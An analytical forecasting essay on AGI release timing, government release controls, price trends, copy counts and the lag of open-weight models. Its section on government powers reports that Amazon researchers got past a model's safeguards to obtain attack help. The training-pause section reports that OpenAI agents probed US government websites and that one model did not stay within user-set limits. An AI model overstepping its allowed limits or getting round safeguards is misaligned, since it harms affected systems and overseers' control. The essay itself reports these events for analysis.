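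Anthropic instead offered that model to selected customers for defensive cybersecurity. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists launch partners including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and more than 40 other organisations got access. By early June, roughly 200 organisations in more than 15 countries had access, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Releases Claude ‘Fable 5’ Publicly, Keeps Mythos 5 for Select Partners*. Anthropic said it did not plan to put the model on general sale and needed better safeguards before releasing models of its class widely. The programmer Willison, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing*, thought the delay was a reasonable trade-off because the security risks seemed credible.

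Selling a model to the public also requires enough chips to serve everyone. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June, customers who paid by usage got full access immediately. Subscribers were to get it at no extra cost for two weeks and then pay by usage until Anthropic had more capacity.

Even then, customers may not get everything the model can do. Fable 5 has the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic reserved for selected partners. Smaller AI systems called classifiers flag requests to Fable 5 about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to train a rival model on its answers. An older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers the flagged requests instead. Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

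### How long releases took in 2026

The dates below come mainly from the developers. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) disclosed test results for GPT-6 Astra before the model was released. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* announced a model that customers could use the same day.

| Model | Known to exist by | First selected customers | General sale |
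|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 24 February | 7 April | Never |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June | Before launch, date unknown | 9 June, suspended from 12 June to 1 July |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7 August | 3 September | September, without advanced cybersecurity features |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Late September | None known | Never |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 30 September | Unknown | Mid-October |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 17 November | Before launch, date unknown | 17 November |

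Claude Mythos Preview reached its first partners 42 days after internal use began. Fable 5 went on sale 105 days after that same starting point, and continuous access began only after 127 days. The last two figures fairly measure how long the public waited for that level of ability, because Anthropic described Mythos 5 as comparable to Mythos Preview or somewhat stronger.

Less is known about the other lags. GPT-6 Astra existed for at least 27 days before its first customers got it. Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that those customers belonged to Daybreak, OpenAI's cybersecurity programme, and that paying ChatGPT users came next. Google released Gemini 4 Argon about two weeks after announcing it, according to Zvi's account. OpenAI put GPT-6.2 Astra on sale as soon as it announced the model, but must have had it for some time before then.

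Of these releases, only Mythos has a date for internal use, so they can't establish a typical lag between internal use and public release. Anthropic also had strong reasons to delay Mythos. In *Claude Mythos*, Zvi calls it the first model since GPT-2, in 2019, that a developer initially withheld from the public entirely. But it isn't the only model to have waited this long, since METR found that Anthropic had kept another unreleased for at least three months.

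### Reasons to sell early and reasons to wait

The most obvious reason to sell an AGI quickly is to earn money for chips. Competition is another. After GPT-6 Astra came out, Claude Fable 5.2 beat it on some programming tests and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored higher on a general index at a lower price, according to Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026). OpenAI released a successor 75 days after GPT-6 Astra. If the leading American company is at most two months ahead, as the AI Futures Project estimates, holding back an AGI for a year would probably let a rival sell one first.

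Developers also learn from having many users. Anthropic keeps business customers' data from its strongest models for 30 days, partly to detect attacks spread over many requests and to find harmless requests that its classifiers block by mistake. Tests before release can't fully reproduce either problem.

But selling access to an AGI can reduce the advantage that makes it valuable. Competitors can train their own models on its answers, and criminals can look for ways around its safeguards. Keeping the AGI secret makes both harder, although someone could still steal its weights.

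The company may also want the AGI for its own research. It can do both, but chips that serve customers are unavailable for experiments. Safety checks also take computing power. OpenAI estimates that monitoring its agents takes roughly 20% as much computation as the work being monitored. The more an AGI speeds up research, the more revenue the company needs from customers to justify using chips to serve them.

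The leading companies have usually sold a strong model within months of building it, which suggests that revenue and competition outweigh the reasons to wait. This may change if AI does most AI research, because a few months of exclusive use could be worth much more. A company could also sell a smaller model and keep the strongest for itself.

### The release of Agent-3-mini in AI 2027

The scenario *AI 2027* describes such a compromise. By March 2027, a fictional company called OpenBrain has an AI, Agent-3, that writes software better than the best human programmers. OpenBrain runs about 200,000 copies of it to do research but doesn't sell it. In July, after rivals release models that approach the automated programmer OpenBrain had in January, OpenBrain announces that it has achieved AGI and releases Agent-3-mini. This smaller model is less capable than Agent-3 but costs a tenth as much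 and is still better than the typical OpenBrain employee.

Outside evaluators get Agent-3-mini only a week before its release. One evaluator retrains the model and finds that it could help amateurs design a biological weapon. OpenBrain sells it anyway, because the model's safeguards are hard to bypass as long as the weights stay on the company's servers.

The four months between Agent-3 and Agent-3-mini are close to the 105 days between internal use of Claude Mythos Preview and the sale of Fable 5. Anthropic's customers were better off than OpenBrain's, because Fable 5 was as capable as the partners' version on most topics. The scenario is one group's story about the future, so it illustrates how an AGI might reach the public but is not evidence of how likely that path is.

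If AI research sped up, the gap between a company's own AI and the public's would grow even if the release delay stayed the same. If the best models improve by 14 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a model that customers get four months after the company does is about 5 points behind the best internal one. At twice that pace, it is about 9 points behind.

### Training and release pauses

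A training pause can delay the first AGI, while a release pause delays only when customers get it. OpenAI did both in the summer of 2026. Right after the Hugging Face break-in, it stopped running its leading models in research clusters where they could execute code or reach the internet. It then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release.

On 7 August OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra was Critical in cybersecurity, and paused internal work with the model that did not meet new security rules. A White House official said OpenAI had told the government about the delay voluntarily (Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September and said a large training run had restarted on 28 August. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the release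 was "a certain number of weeks" late.

Anthropic announced on 31 August that it had also paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. In late September the Associated Press reported that OpenAI had again paused training of its latest models, after its agents probed US government websites. Days later, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October, because the model did not reliably stay within the limits its users set. GPT-6.2 Astra went on sale two and a half to seven weeks after GPT-6.1 Astra could have been expected, depending on the planned date in October.

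The delays to public access that can be dated lasted weeks, so they would hardly change a forecast of AGI in the 2030s. They matter more to a forecast for 2027, because a few weeks could move the date into the next year. They also show that developers will delay public access because of a hacking risk, though this is weak evidence about how long they would wait if an AGI seemed dangerous.

### Government powers over release

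The US government has already taken a leading model off the market. On 12 June, three days after Fable 5 went on sale, it ordered Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals, inside or outside the country, access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company shut off both models for everyone because it could not check each user's nationality. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that the order came from the Commerce Department.

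The department used export controls, which usually restrict the sale of goods and technology abroad. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig calls this an escalation in the government's use of export controls on AI. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, so the same power could restrict internal use of an AGI as well as its sale.

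The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They had prompted the model to identify software flaws and, in one case, to demonstrate an attack. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that all the other models the company tested, including much weaker ones, could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases, and the government lifted its controls on 30 June.

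Nobody outside the talks could confidently predict when the suspension would end. In mid-June, prediction markets gave a 58% to 67% chance that Americans would regain access by 1 July, according to Tech Jacks Solutions (2026). House members from both parties asked for the order's legal justification. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) describes the outcome as a fragile truce.

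Much of the US system still depends on cooperation. Anthropic has promised to give the government early access to models that advance abilities relevant to national security, so that officials can test them before release. The company also wants a law that would let the government block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent process. California requires large developers to publish safety information when they release a leading model, but they don't need the state's permission to release it.

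The European Union has clearer powers. Its AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers that break these rules. It can also ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model that poses a serious risk, and fine the developer if it refuses. The Act mainly covers models on the European market, so the Commission has much less control over a model that an American company uses only for its own research.

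Since August 2023, China has required companies to pass a security assessment and file details of their algorithms before they offer the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. The rules exempt organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the Chinese public, so a Chinese laboratory could have an AGI for some time before the rules applied.

### Announcement and availability in forecasts

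Forecasts can give different dates for the same AGI because some use the date it is announced and others the date it goes on sale. Suppose a company begins using an AGI internally on 1 October 2029, and each later step takes as long as it did for Anthropic's Mythos models.

| Step | Date |
|---|---|
| Internal use begins | 1 October 2029 |
| The company describes the system and gives it to selected partners | 12 November 2029 |
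| General sale begins, with some topics restricted | 14 January 2030 |

A question that asks when an AGI is first publicly described, like those on Metaculus, would resolve to 2029 if the system met its other criteria. The Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP panel requires a commercially available system, which would make the date 2030. Commercial availability is harder to judge when only selected partners have access. Claude Mythos Preview had a list price from April, but most companies could not buy it, so people could reasonably disagree about whether it qualified.

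An announcement can be ambiguous too. OpenAI's president said in September that he believed AGI had arrived, but left users to decide whether GPT-6 Astra met the definition, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). His statement could not count as proof for a forecast that requires the developer to claim success on a particular checklist.

Restrictions would affect LEAP's date most, because its standard applies to every desk job. A service like Fable 5 could not meet that standard while a weaker model answered most biology questions, even if the stronger model could do a biologist's desk work. The restrictions affect fewer than 5% of sessions, but those sessions are concentrated in a few occupations, so the service would still fall short. The panel might have to wait until the company lifted the restrictions, or decide that access for vetted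 biologists was enough. By OpenAI's definition, which concerns what a system can do, the stronger model could already be an AGI.

Whether a forecast was right can depend on what a product is called. The forecasting company FutureSearch gave a 10% chance that Google would make the flagship version of Gemini 4 generally available by 15 March 2027, and a 50% chance by 15 June. If Gemini 4 Argon was that flagship, Google released it about five months before the earlier date. But FutureSearch assumed that the first stage of training began on 21 July 2026, so its forecast may refer to a later model and could still prove correct.

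## Price and number of copies

Customers may be able to buy an AGI long before it is cheap enough for ordinary work. Its price will depend on how much computation it needs for an hour's work, how many companies sell something comparable, and how many chips those companies have. The more computation each copy needs, the fewer copies can run at once on the same chips.

### What would make AGI a commodity

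A commodity is a product, such as wheat or electricity, that buyers choose almost entirely by price because one supplier's is as good as another's. AGI would become one if several companies sold interchangeable systems, customers could switch between them easily, competition pushed prices close to running costs, and there were enough chips to meet demand. In 2026, the AI market is much closer to this for older levels of ability than for the newest.

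Few companies can supply the newest models. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) counted only five that had been able to spend the billions of dollars a leading model costs, and judged that three of them were getting little for their money. By November, customers could choose between strong models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. There is much more choice among less capable models. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) collected list prices for 3,208 models from 86 providers.

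Switching models is technically easy, since marketplaces such as OpenRouter give developers access to hundreds of them. But two models with the same benchmark score can fail at different tasks, so a firm that changes supplier has to test its agents again. Zhu also cites research that found wide price differences between models of comparable ability, which would be unusual for a true commodity.

Sellers rarely cut a model's price after release. In Zhu's data, the list prices of existing models fell by only about 7% a year between January 2025 and July 2026. Sellers compete mainly by releasing new models that offer more ability at a similar price. The premium for ability has also shrunk. By one of Zhu's estimates, a model one standard deviation more capable than another cost about 3.5 times as much in the earliest 13-month period and 1.9 times as much in the latest. Open-weight models are probably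 priced closest to what they cost to run, because any company with chips can serve them.

Chips are what the market lacks most. The world's AI computing capacity has grown 1,000-fold since the start of 2022, according to Second Thoughts, yet Anthropic still didn't have enough to keep Claude Fable 5 in its ordinary subscriptions beyond two weeks after launch.

AGI would have one supplier at first. If rivals are only a few months behind, customers could soon have a choice of suppliers, but building enough chips could take years.

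### Why estimates of falling prices disagree

Developers usually charge by the token, a word or part of a word that the model reads or writes. The price of a task is therefore:

price per task = price per token × tokens used

A new model can cost less per token but more per task, because it may write much longer reasoning before it answers.

Epoch AI found the steepest falls by tracking the price per token of models that reach a fixed benchmark score. In March 2023, matching GPT-4's score on a set of PhD-level science questions cost $37.50 per million tokens. By December 2024, a model that did better cost $0.12. Epoch AI's fitted trend shows the price of reaching this score falling 40-fold each year. For other scores, the annual fall ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold. Epoch AI warned that the fastest falls were recent and might not last.

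In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) instead calculated the cost of running a whole benchmark, which accounts for the extra tokens. They also used many more models and left out 2023, when prices may have fallen unusually fast. Among models that offered the best performance for their price, the cost of a given score fell about 5-fold a year on science questions and 12-fold on mathematics. Their estimate for software was also about 5-fold, but it came from only 13 data points and was consistent with no fall.

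The same researchers found that the cost of getting the best score at the time rose 3-fold to 18-fold a year. Record scores required larger models and more reasoning, which outweighed the falling price of tokens. OpenAI, for example, spent about $3,000 per task to run its o3 model on the ARC-AGI puzzles in 2024. The first AGI will presumably set records too, so it could start out very expensive even if the price of the same ability then falls quickly.

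Zhu measured the whole market rather than its cheapest models, and found a much slower fall:

| Estimate | What it measures | Period | Change per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Price per token at a fixed score | April 2023 to March 2025 | 9-fold to 900-fold fall |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Cost of a benchmark run at a fixed score | April 2024 to November 2025 | 5-fold to 10-fold fall |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Cost of a record score | April 2024 to November 2025 | 3-fold to 18-fold rise |
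| Zhu | Price per token, adjusted for ability | January 2025 to July 2026 | 40% fall |

Du (2026) also groups models by market tier in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* and finds that token prices halve every 1.1 years for economy models and every 1.55 years for mid-range ones. At these rates, prices fall by 47% and 36% a year, close to Zhu's figure.

The annual fall depends heavily on which months are included. All of the fall in Zhu's main index took place in 2025, with none between January and July 2026. Starting one month later reduces the annual fall to 35%. Adding August 2026 raises it to 52%, but Zhu's source of prices changed that month.

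Zhu could not establish that the price per completed task had fallen. This is weak evidence that the price stayed flat, because the token counts came from a single measurement in the summer of 2026, which Zhu applied to all the earlier months. Zhu's data also covered only 14 of the 87 models in a study by Emberson and Roodman. That study found that the cost of completing tasks had fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023.

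When an ability becomes affordable depends mostly on the price per task of the cheapest system that has it, so the 5-fold to 10-fold range is the most useful guide. The range may still be too optimistic for AGI, because a small model can match a large one on a benchmark without matching it across every kind of office work.

### Applying the five-times limit

The Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP panel counts a system as AGI only if its inference cost is at most five times that of equivalent human labour. For a professional who costs $60 an hour, the limit is $300. Suppose the first system with the required ability costs $3,000 to do what she does in an hour. Its price must fall tenfold to qualify, which takes:

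months = 12 × log(3,000 / 300) / log(annual fall)

The table also shows how long it would take the system to become as cheap as the professional.

| Annual fall in the price per task | Months to $300 | Months to $60 |
|---|---|---|
| 50-fold | 7 | 12 |
| 10-fold | 12 | 20 |
| 5-fold | 17 | 29 |
| 40% | 54 | 92 |
| None | Never | Never |

The top row is close to Epoch AI's trend for GPT-4-level performance, but that trend is for the price of tokens, so it applies here only if the number of tokens the system uses for each task stays the same. The cost limit would delay LEAP's date by 12 to 17 months at the rates Gundlach and colleagues found, and by four and a half years at Zhu's rate.

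LEAP's definition covers every desk job, including low-paid ones. If a clerk costs $15 an hour, the limit for her work is $75, and a system that starts at $3,000 would take 19 months to reach it if its price fell 10-fold a year. But clerical tasks may take less computation than a lawyer's or an engineer's, so the starting price could also be lower.

A system that met the limit would still not be attractive to most employers. If it cost $300 an hour, a firm would use it where speed matters or where it cannot find staff, and would keep paying people $60 an hour for other work. The limit also refers to the cost of inference, and a seller with no competition could charge customers far more than that.

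### How many copies could run

The number of copies that a company can run at once is:

copies = F / (c × r)

F is the number of operations per second that the chips can usefully perform, c is the number of operations needed for each token, and r is the number of tokens per second that each copy of the AI worker needs. With F = 10^20 and c = 4 × 10^11, the chips process 250 million tokens a second, which is enough for 25 million copies at r = 10 or 2.5 million at r = 100.

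A full-time employee works about 2,000 hours a year, while a copy could work day and night, or 8,760 hours. So 2.5 million copies could do the work of 11 million full-time employees, assuming each copy works at a person's pace and nobody has to redo its work.

The value of F is the easiest to justify. A developer that performs 5 × 10^26 training operations in 58 days averages 10^20 per second. It could run the finished model on the same chips, though how many it would use to serve customers is a business decision.

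The figure of 4 × 10^11 operations per token is a guess, because nobody knows how large an AGI would be. A language model performs roughly two operations per token for each weight it uses, so this figure implies a model that uses 200 billion weights for each token.

The number of tokens per second is an even weaker guess. People speak at around three tokens a second, but a model may write pages of reasoning to reach a one-line answer. The number of tokens a task takes also changes quickly. gu-log's *AI Inference Costs Drop 5-10x Every Year* (2026), a second-hand account of Epoch AI's work, reports that o4-mini needed 43 million tokens to score about 27% on a set of university-level mathematics problems in April 2025, and that GPT-5.2 matched that score with 5 million eight months later.

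Google's traffic provides a rough check. *Industrialising Intelligence* (Heffernan, 2026) cites the company's statement in May 2026 that it processed over 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month, or about 1.2 billion a second. At 10 to 100 tokens a second per worker, Google would already be running the equivalent of 12 million to 120 million workers, which is clearly wrong. Models read many of those tokens rather than write them, and small models handle some of them. Agents also reread the same material at every step, and on OpenRouter more than 85% of their tokens come from stored prompts. An AGI that worked this way could process thousands of tokens a second, though rereading stored text takes less computation than writing new text.

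By the figures in Epoch AI's *GATE*, 10^20 operations a second is the full output of about 105,000 H100 chips, which would cost $3.2 billion. Spread over four years and 2.5 million copies of the AGI, that is less than 4 cents an hour per copy. Chips rarely reach their full output, but even if the company needed ten times as many, they would cost less than 40 cents an hour per copy, excluding electricity and buildings.

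An AGI that cost $3,000 an hour to run would therefore need thousands of times more computation than these inputs assume, and even the larger set of chips could run only about 300 copies. So a forecaster can't assume both a $3,000 hourly running cost and millions of copies on these chips. Either the first AGI is expensive to run and scarce, or it is cheap to run and most of its price is profit.

### Genewein's projections

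Genewein's *What comes after AGI?* (2026), an essay that the DeepMind Institute published on 19 November, gives much larger numbers. Tim Genewein, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, uses the term "cognitive industrialization" for mental work becoming cheap and standardised, the way much physical work did with the arrival of machines.

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), the longer report behind the essay, estimates that effective compute grows tenfold a year, or 10 billion-fold in a decade. The estimate is rounded down from 11.25, the product of three annual growth rates: 1.5 for computation per dollar, 2.5 for spending on hardware and 3 for the efficiency of algorithms. The cost of a fixed job doesn't depend on total spending, so it falls by a factor of only about 4 a year. At that rate, a job that needs $1 billion of computation today would cost about $15,000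 in eight years and just under $1,000 in ten.

A 4-fold fall a year is slower than most estimates for a fixed benchmark score because it leaves out price competition. At that rate, the price of the hypothetical AGI would fall from $3,000 to $300 in 20 months.

According to *Что будет после AGI*, an article on the Russian site iXBT, Genewein also finds that, even with physical and economic limits, the world could run over 1,000 times as many agents of today's quality by 2030, and over a billion times as many within a decade. Mediafax's *De la inteligența artificială generală la „superinteligență”* stresses that the essay's figures extrapolate past trends and are not firm predictions.

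The ten-year figure depends on very optimistic inputs. If spending grew 2.5-fold a year from *GATE*'s default of $200 billion, it would reach $1.9 quadrillion after a decade, more than ten times the world's current annual output. If spending stayed flat, better hardware and threefold yearly gains in efficiency would multiply the number of agents by about 3 million over the decade. A billionfold increase without more spending would require efficiency to grow more than fivefold a year. The longer report cites one estimate of sixfold growth, but for training models rather than running them.

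Genewein and colleagues think falling costs are highly likely to make suppliers interchangeable, at least for the work that today's AI can do. That is plausible because several companies already sell such systems. The claim is less convincing for a new AGI, since a company with no rival could keep its price high however little the system cost to run. Genewein and colleagues also say costs might fall more slowly because more advanced AI may need much more computation, developers may use new chips for research instead of to serve customers, and attackers and defenders in cybersecurity may each use far more AI as it gets cheaper.

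### What a shortage of chips would do

If chips were scarce, the price of an AGI would depend on what customers were willing to pay, not on what it cost to run. Suppose a company can run 2.5 million copies for $5 an hour each, and customers would want 20 million copies at $60 an hour but only 2.5 million at $500. The company could charge $500, a hundred times its running cost, and still find customers for every copy. Customers would then use AGI to design chips, develop drugs or handle large lawsuits, and would still employ people for bookkeeping.

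If the company kept its price at $60 to please customers or regulators, it would have to ration access through usage caps, waiting lists or priority for large accounts. It might also keep many copies for its own research.

Demand could stay ahead of supply for a long time because agents don't need a person to type each request. The number of tokens Google processes each month rose about 330-fold in the two years to May 2026. On OpenRouter, agents' use has grown 37-fold since early February and people's use 5-fold, according to a Menlo Ventures report that Heffernan cites. Menlo Ventures is an investment firm that owns part of OpenRouter, and Heffernan's company sells AI software, so both benefit if demand seems to be soaring. Token counts also overstate the growth in useful work, for the same reasons they overstate the number of workers.

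More efficient models would probably relieve a shortage sooner than new chip factories would. If each task came to need a tenth of the computation, the company in the example could run 25 million copies on the same chips. Customers wanted only 20 million at $60, so the company would have to charge less to sell all 25 million.

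## Open-weight and open-source release

People could run and modify their own AGI only after someone published the weights of a model that capable. The publisher would not have to be the company that built the first AGI. In 2026, the best downloadable models were roughly four to ten months behind the best models on sale, depending on the test. A forecast of open AGI depends on how long that lag would be for a much more capable system, and on whether anyone would publish one at all.

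### What open source requires

The Open Source Initiative (OSI), which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, extended the idea to AI in 2024. As ADMIN Magazine's *Open Source AI Definition Now Available* reports, people must be free to use the system for any purpose without asking permission, study how it works, modify it and share it. The Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* explains what a developer has to supply to make those freedoms practical:

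- the weights, on terms that allow all four freedoms;
- the code that prepared the training data and the code that trained the model;
- all the training data that the developer can legally share;
- a detailed description of the rest, so that others can assemble something similar.

A hospital could therefore withhold its patients' records and still release an open-source model. Some critics want developers to publish all their training data. The OSI replies that this would limit open-source AI to the tiny range of systems that developers can train on open data alone.

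None of the leading open models seems to meet the definition. Mozilla examined sixteen notable releases in August for *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) and found that none included the required information about data. Some also restrict use. Epoch AI lists Google's Gemma 4 as open for restricted use only, but the Chinese models GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro as unrestricted. The models that passed when OSI volunteers tested the definition, such as OLMo and Pythia, are older and much weaker. A Swiss public consortium has released a national model with its weights, data and training code. This model comes much closer to meeting the definition, but it is not among the leaders either.

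Most forecasts of "open" AGI are about the release of weights, which alone would be enough to run an AGI and change its behaviour. Outsiders would also need the code and data to rebuild it from scratch or check what it was trained on. An AGI that meets the Open Source Initiative's definition of open source could therefore come much later than an open-weight one.

### How far behind open models are

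Epoch AI measures how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the open-weight model with the highest score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and looked for the most recent date on which no closed model had been significantly better. The average lag was four months. Epoch AI's earlier analysis, which covered January 2023 to October 2025, found an average of three months.

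The estimated lag depends heavily on the word "significantly". Epoch AI recalculates the index many times from random resamples of the benchmark results, and counts an open model as having caught up even if it scores higher than the closed model in only 5% of them. Kimi K2.6, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in April 2026, scored 151.6, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 in November 2025. The uncertainty in both scores is larger than the difference between them, so the method can treat them as equal. If the open model's own score has to be higher, the average lag rises to six months. The average gap of 8 points also suggests a longer lag, because the best closed models gain 14 points a year and so take almost seven months to gain 8.

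*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), measures how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones in hacking ability. It tests models on 70 short tasks and on simulated company networks that an agent has to break into step by step. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. On the networks, it matched a leading closed model from almost seven months earlier. AISI had found a lag of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, so the gap in hacking ability has narrowed.

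Open models lag further behind closed ones when developers can't see the test questions in advance. *How far behind are open models* uses 17 benchmarks to measure the time between a closed model first reaching a given score and an open model matching it. The lag is 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months on private ones. Public questions can end up in training data, and developers can tune their models to them. The private figure may be somewhat too high, because testers often run Chinese models through outside hosts to protect their questions, and a host's faulty set-up can make a model perform worse.

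For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, downloaded the model's weights and ran them on servers it rented. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in coding ability. On CAISI's private test, which asks a model to rewrite programs in another programming language, GLM-5.2 passed 42% of the checks and Opus 4.8 passed 61%. GLM-5.2 also scored well below the older Opus 4.6. Overall, CAISI judged it similar to GPT-5.2, which was then six months old.

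Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* adds a newer estimate for cybersecurity, which puts Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, 6 to 7 months behind.

| Estimate | Evidence | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | ECI, 2023 to 2025 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | ECI, January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 by the stricter rule |
| *How far behind are open models* | Public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models* | Private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months |
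| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Overall ability of GLM-5.2 | 6 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

Hugging Face, which benefits if open models succeed, gives a shorter range of 2 to 5 months, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Open source*.

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April. If Chinese models were four months behind, one of similar ability should have existed by August. The AI Futures Project made this check that month and thought that none did. Test results from the same period support that view. *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, in The Decoder, reports that when AISI and CAISI jointly tested Moonshot's newer Kimi K3, it beat GLM-5.2 but was far behind the leading American models at exploiting software flaws. Mythos Preview was exceptionally strong for its date, particularly at hacking, so this check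 is harsher than an average over many models. It still suggests that four months is too short for the abilities that matter most.

All these estimates compare open models with closed models that testers can use. Open models lag further behind a laboratory's best internal model. Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview for 105 days before the public could buy a comparable model, so an open model four months behind the public model would be about seven and a half months behind the internal one.

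### How followers catch up

Companies behind the leaders save time by learning what works. Leading companies publish some of their methods, and researchers who change jobs take others with them. A product launch also shows that an approach is worth pursuing. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, in September 2024. The Chinese company DeepSeek followed 4.3 months later by publishing the weights of its own reasoning model, R1, which reached several of the same benchmark scores.

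Training a model of a given ability also takes less compute over time. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with about 6 × 10^24 operations, less than a tenth of its estimate for GPT-5, which came out six months earlier and scored only 2 points higher on the ECI. If efficiency triples every year, six months of progress explains a factor of about 1.7. The rest of the gap could come from errors in what Epoch AI calls a speculative estimate for GPT-5, from tuning Kimi K2.5 to benchmarks, or from training it on another model's answers.

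In distillation, a developer sends a stronger model many questions, collects the answers, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. The developer then doesn't have to discover everything for itself, though its model copies only the behaviour that the questions bring out. The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 is so far behind at exploiting software flaws. This would make sense if the leading companies block answers about hacking, because a developer cannot copy answers it never receives. Companies also try to detect and stop distillation, but a customer copying a model can look much like one using it heavily.

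Anyone who stole the weights would not need to catch up. At 8 bits per weight, a model with a trillion weights is a file of about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. A thief could take it by hacking or with help from an insider. Zvi reported in October that OpenAI had caught an employee planting a physical bug. Lifland and colleagues think that if an American company trains a superhuman AI researcher soon, China will probably be able to steal the training recipe and perhaps the weights. But a government that stole an AGI would have strong reasons to keep the weights to itself rather than release them openly.

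If a developer kept its AGI private, rivals would find it harder to match than today's models because they could not train their own models on its answers. They would have to steal it or do more of the research themselves.

### What could end the pattern

The companies that publish the strongest open models don't have to keep doing so. According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), Chinese developers gave up revenue for trust and worldwide adoption. That trade gets harder to justify as training costs rise, because any company with chips can host a published model and undercut its developer. Alibaba released the newest version of its flagship Qwen model without the weights, as Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*.

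Nvidia has a different incentive because it sells chips and gains when more people run models, whoever made them. Mint's *Nvidia launches Nemotron 4 as Jensen Huang returns as CEO* reports that the company has committed more than $100 billion over five years to its own computing capacity, and that a growing share will support training open models. Nvidia plans to release the first large Nemotron 4 model in early 2027. Open models could therefore survive even if every Chinese company stopped publishing them, as long as Nvidia's models kept up.

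Developers have also begun to take precautions before releasing models that can hack. Ding and Anderson report that Tencent and Moonshot reduced the offensive abilities of their latest models before release, and that Z.ai warned organisations about flaws in their systems before publishing GLM-5.3 in August. The security company CrowdStrike had found hackers using DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries. A developer can remove one dangerous skill and still release the rest of the model openly, but this would be difficult with an AGI, because a system that can write and check any software can probably also attack it.

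China's government could force the issue. On 16 October, its commerce ministry proposed adding 40 technologies to its list of controlled exports, 23 of them related to AI. Shivam (2026), in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*, lists the thresholds for large models, which include:

- at least 10^26 training operations;
- at least two trillion parameters;
- a place among the world's top ten on relevant leaderboards.

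Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-V4-Pro used about a tenth of that computation. But any Chinese AGI would almost certainly rank in the top ten. The draft doesn't cover access through websites, apps and programming interfaces, so a Chinese company could sell an AGI worldwide as a service but would still need permission to publish its weights.

The ministry took comments on the draft until 15 November but ordered companies to register such exports immediately. Within a week, a state-affiliated account said that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to release models openly, according to *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026). This suggests that Beijing doesn't intend to stop open releases for now. Thorbecke, in *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)*, reads the proposal as a sign that Beijing could stop them. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, notes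 that Xi Jinping's July speech endorsing open-source AI also called for security and control. Webster thinks the government has not yet decided how to balance openness with control.

American policy has been more permissive. Mozilla reports that Washington debated a ban on open models and decided against it. The White House's voluntary system for reviewing cyber risks doesn't cover open models, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. A serious attack using an open model could quickly change this policy.

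Faster progress at the leading companies would lengthen the lag even if nobody changed their policy. Suppose open models are 8 points behind on the ECI and gain 14 points a year. If the leader also gains 14, the lag stays at about seven months. If using AI to do AI research doubles the leader's pace to 28 points a year while followers continue at 14, after one year the leader will be 36 points above where the followers started. Followers would take 36/14, or about 2.6 years, to reach that level, so the lag would have grown from seven months to 19. They could limit the increase by using the AI systems they can buy or download to speed up their own research.

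### Dates for an open AGI

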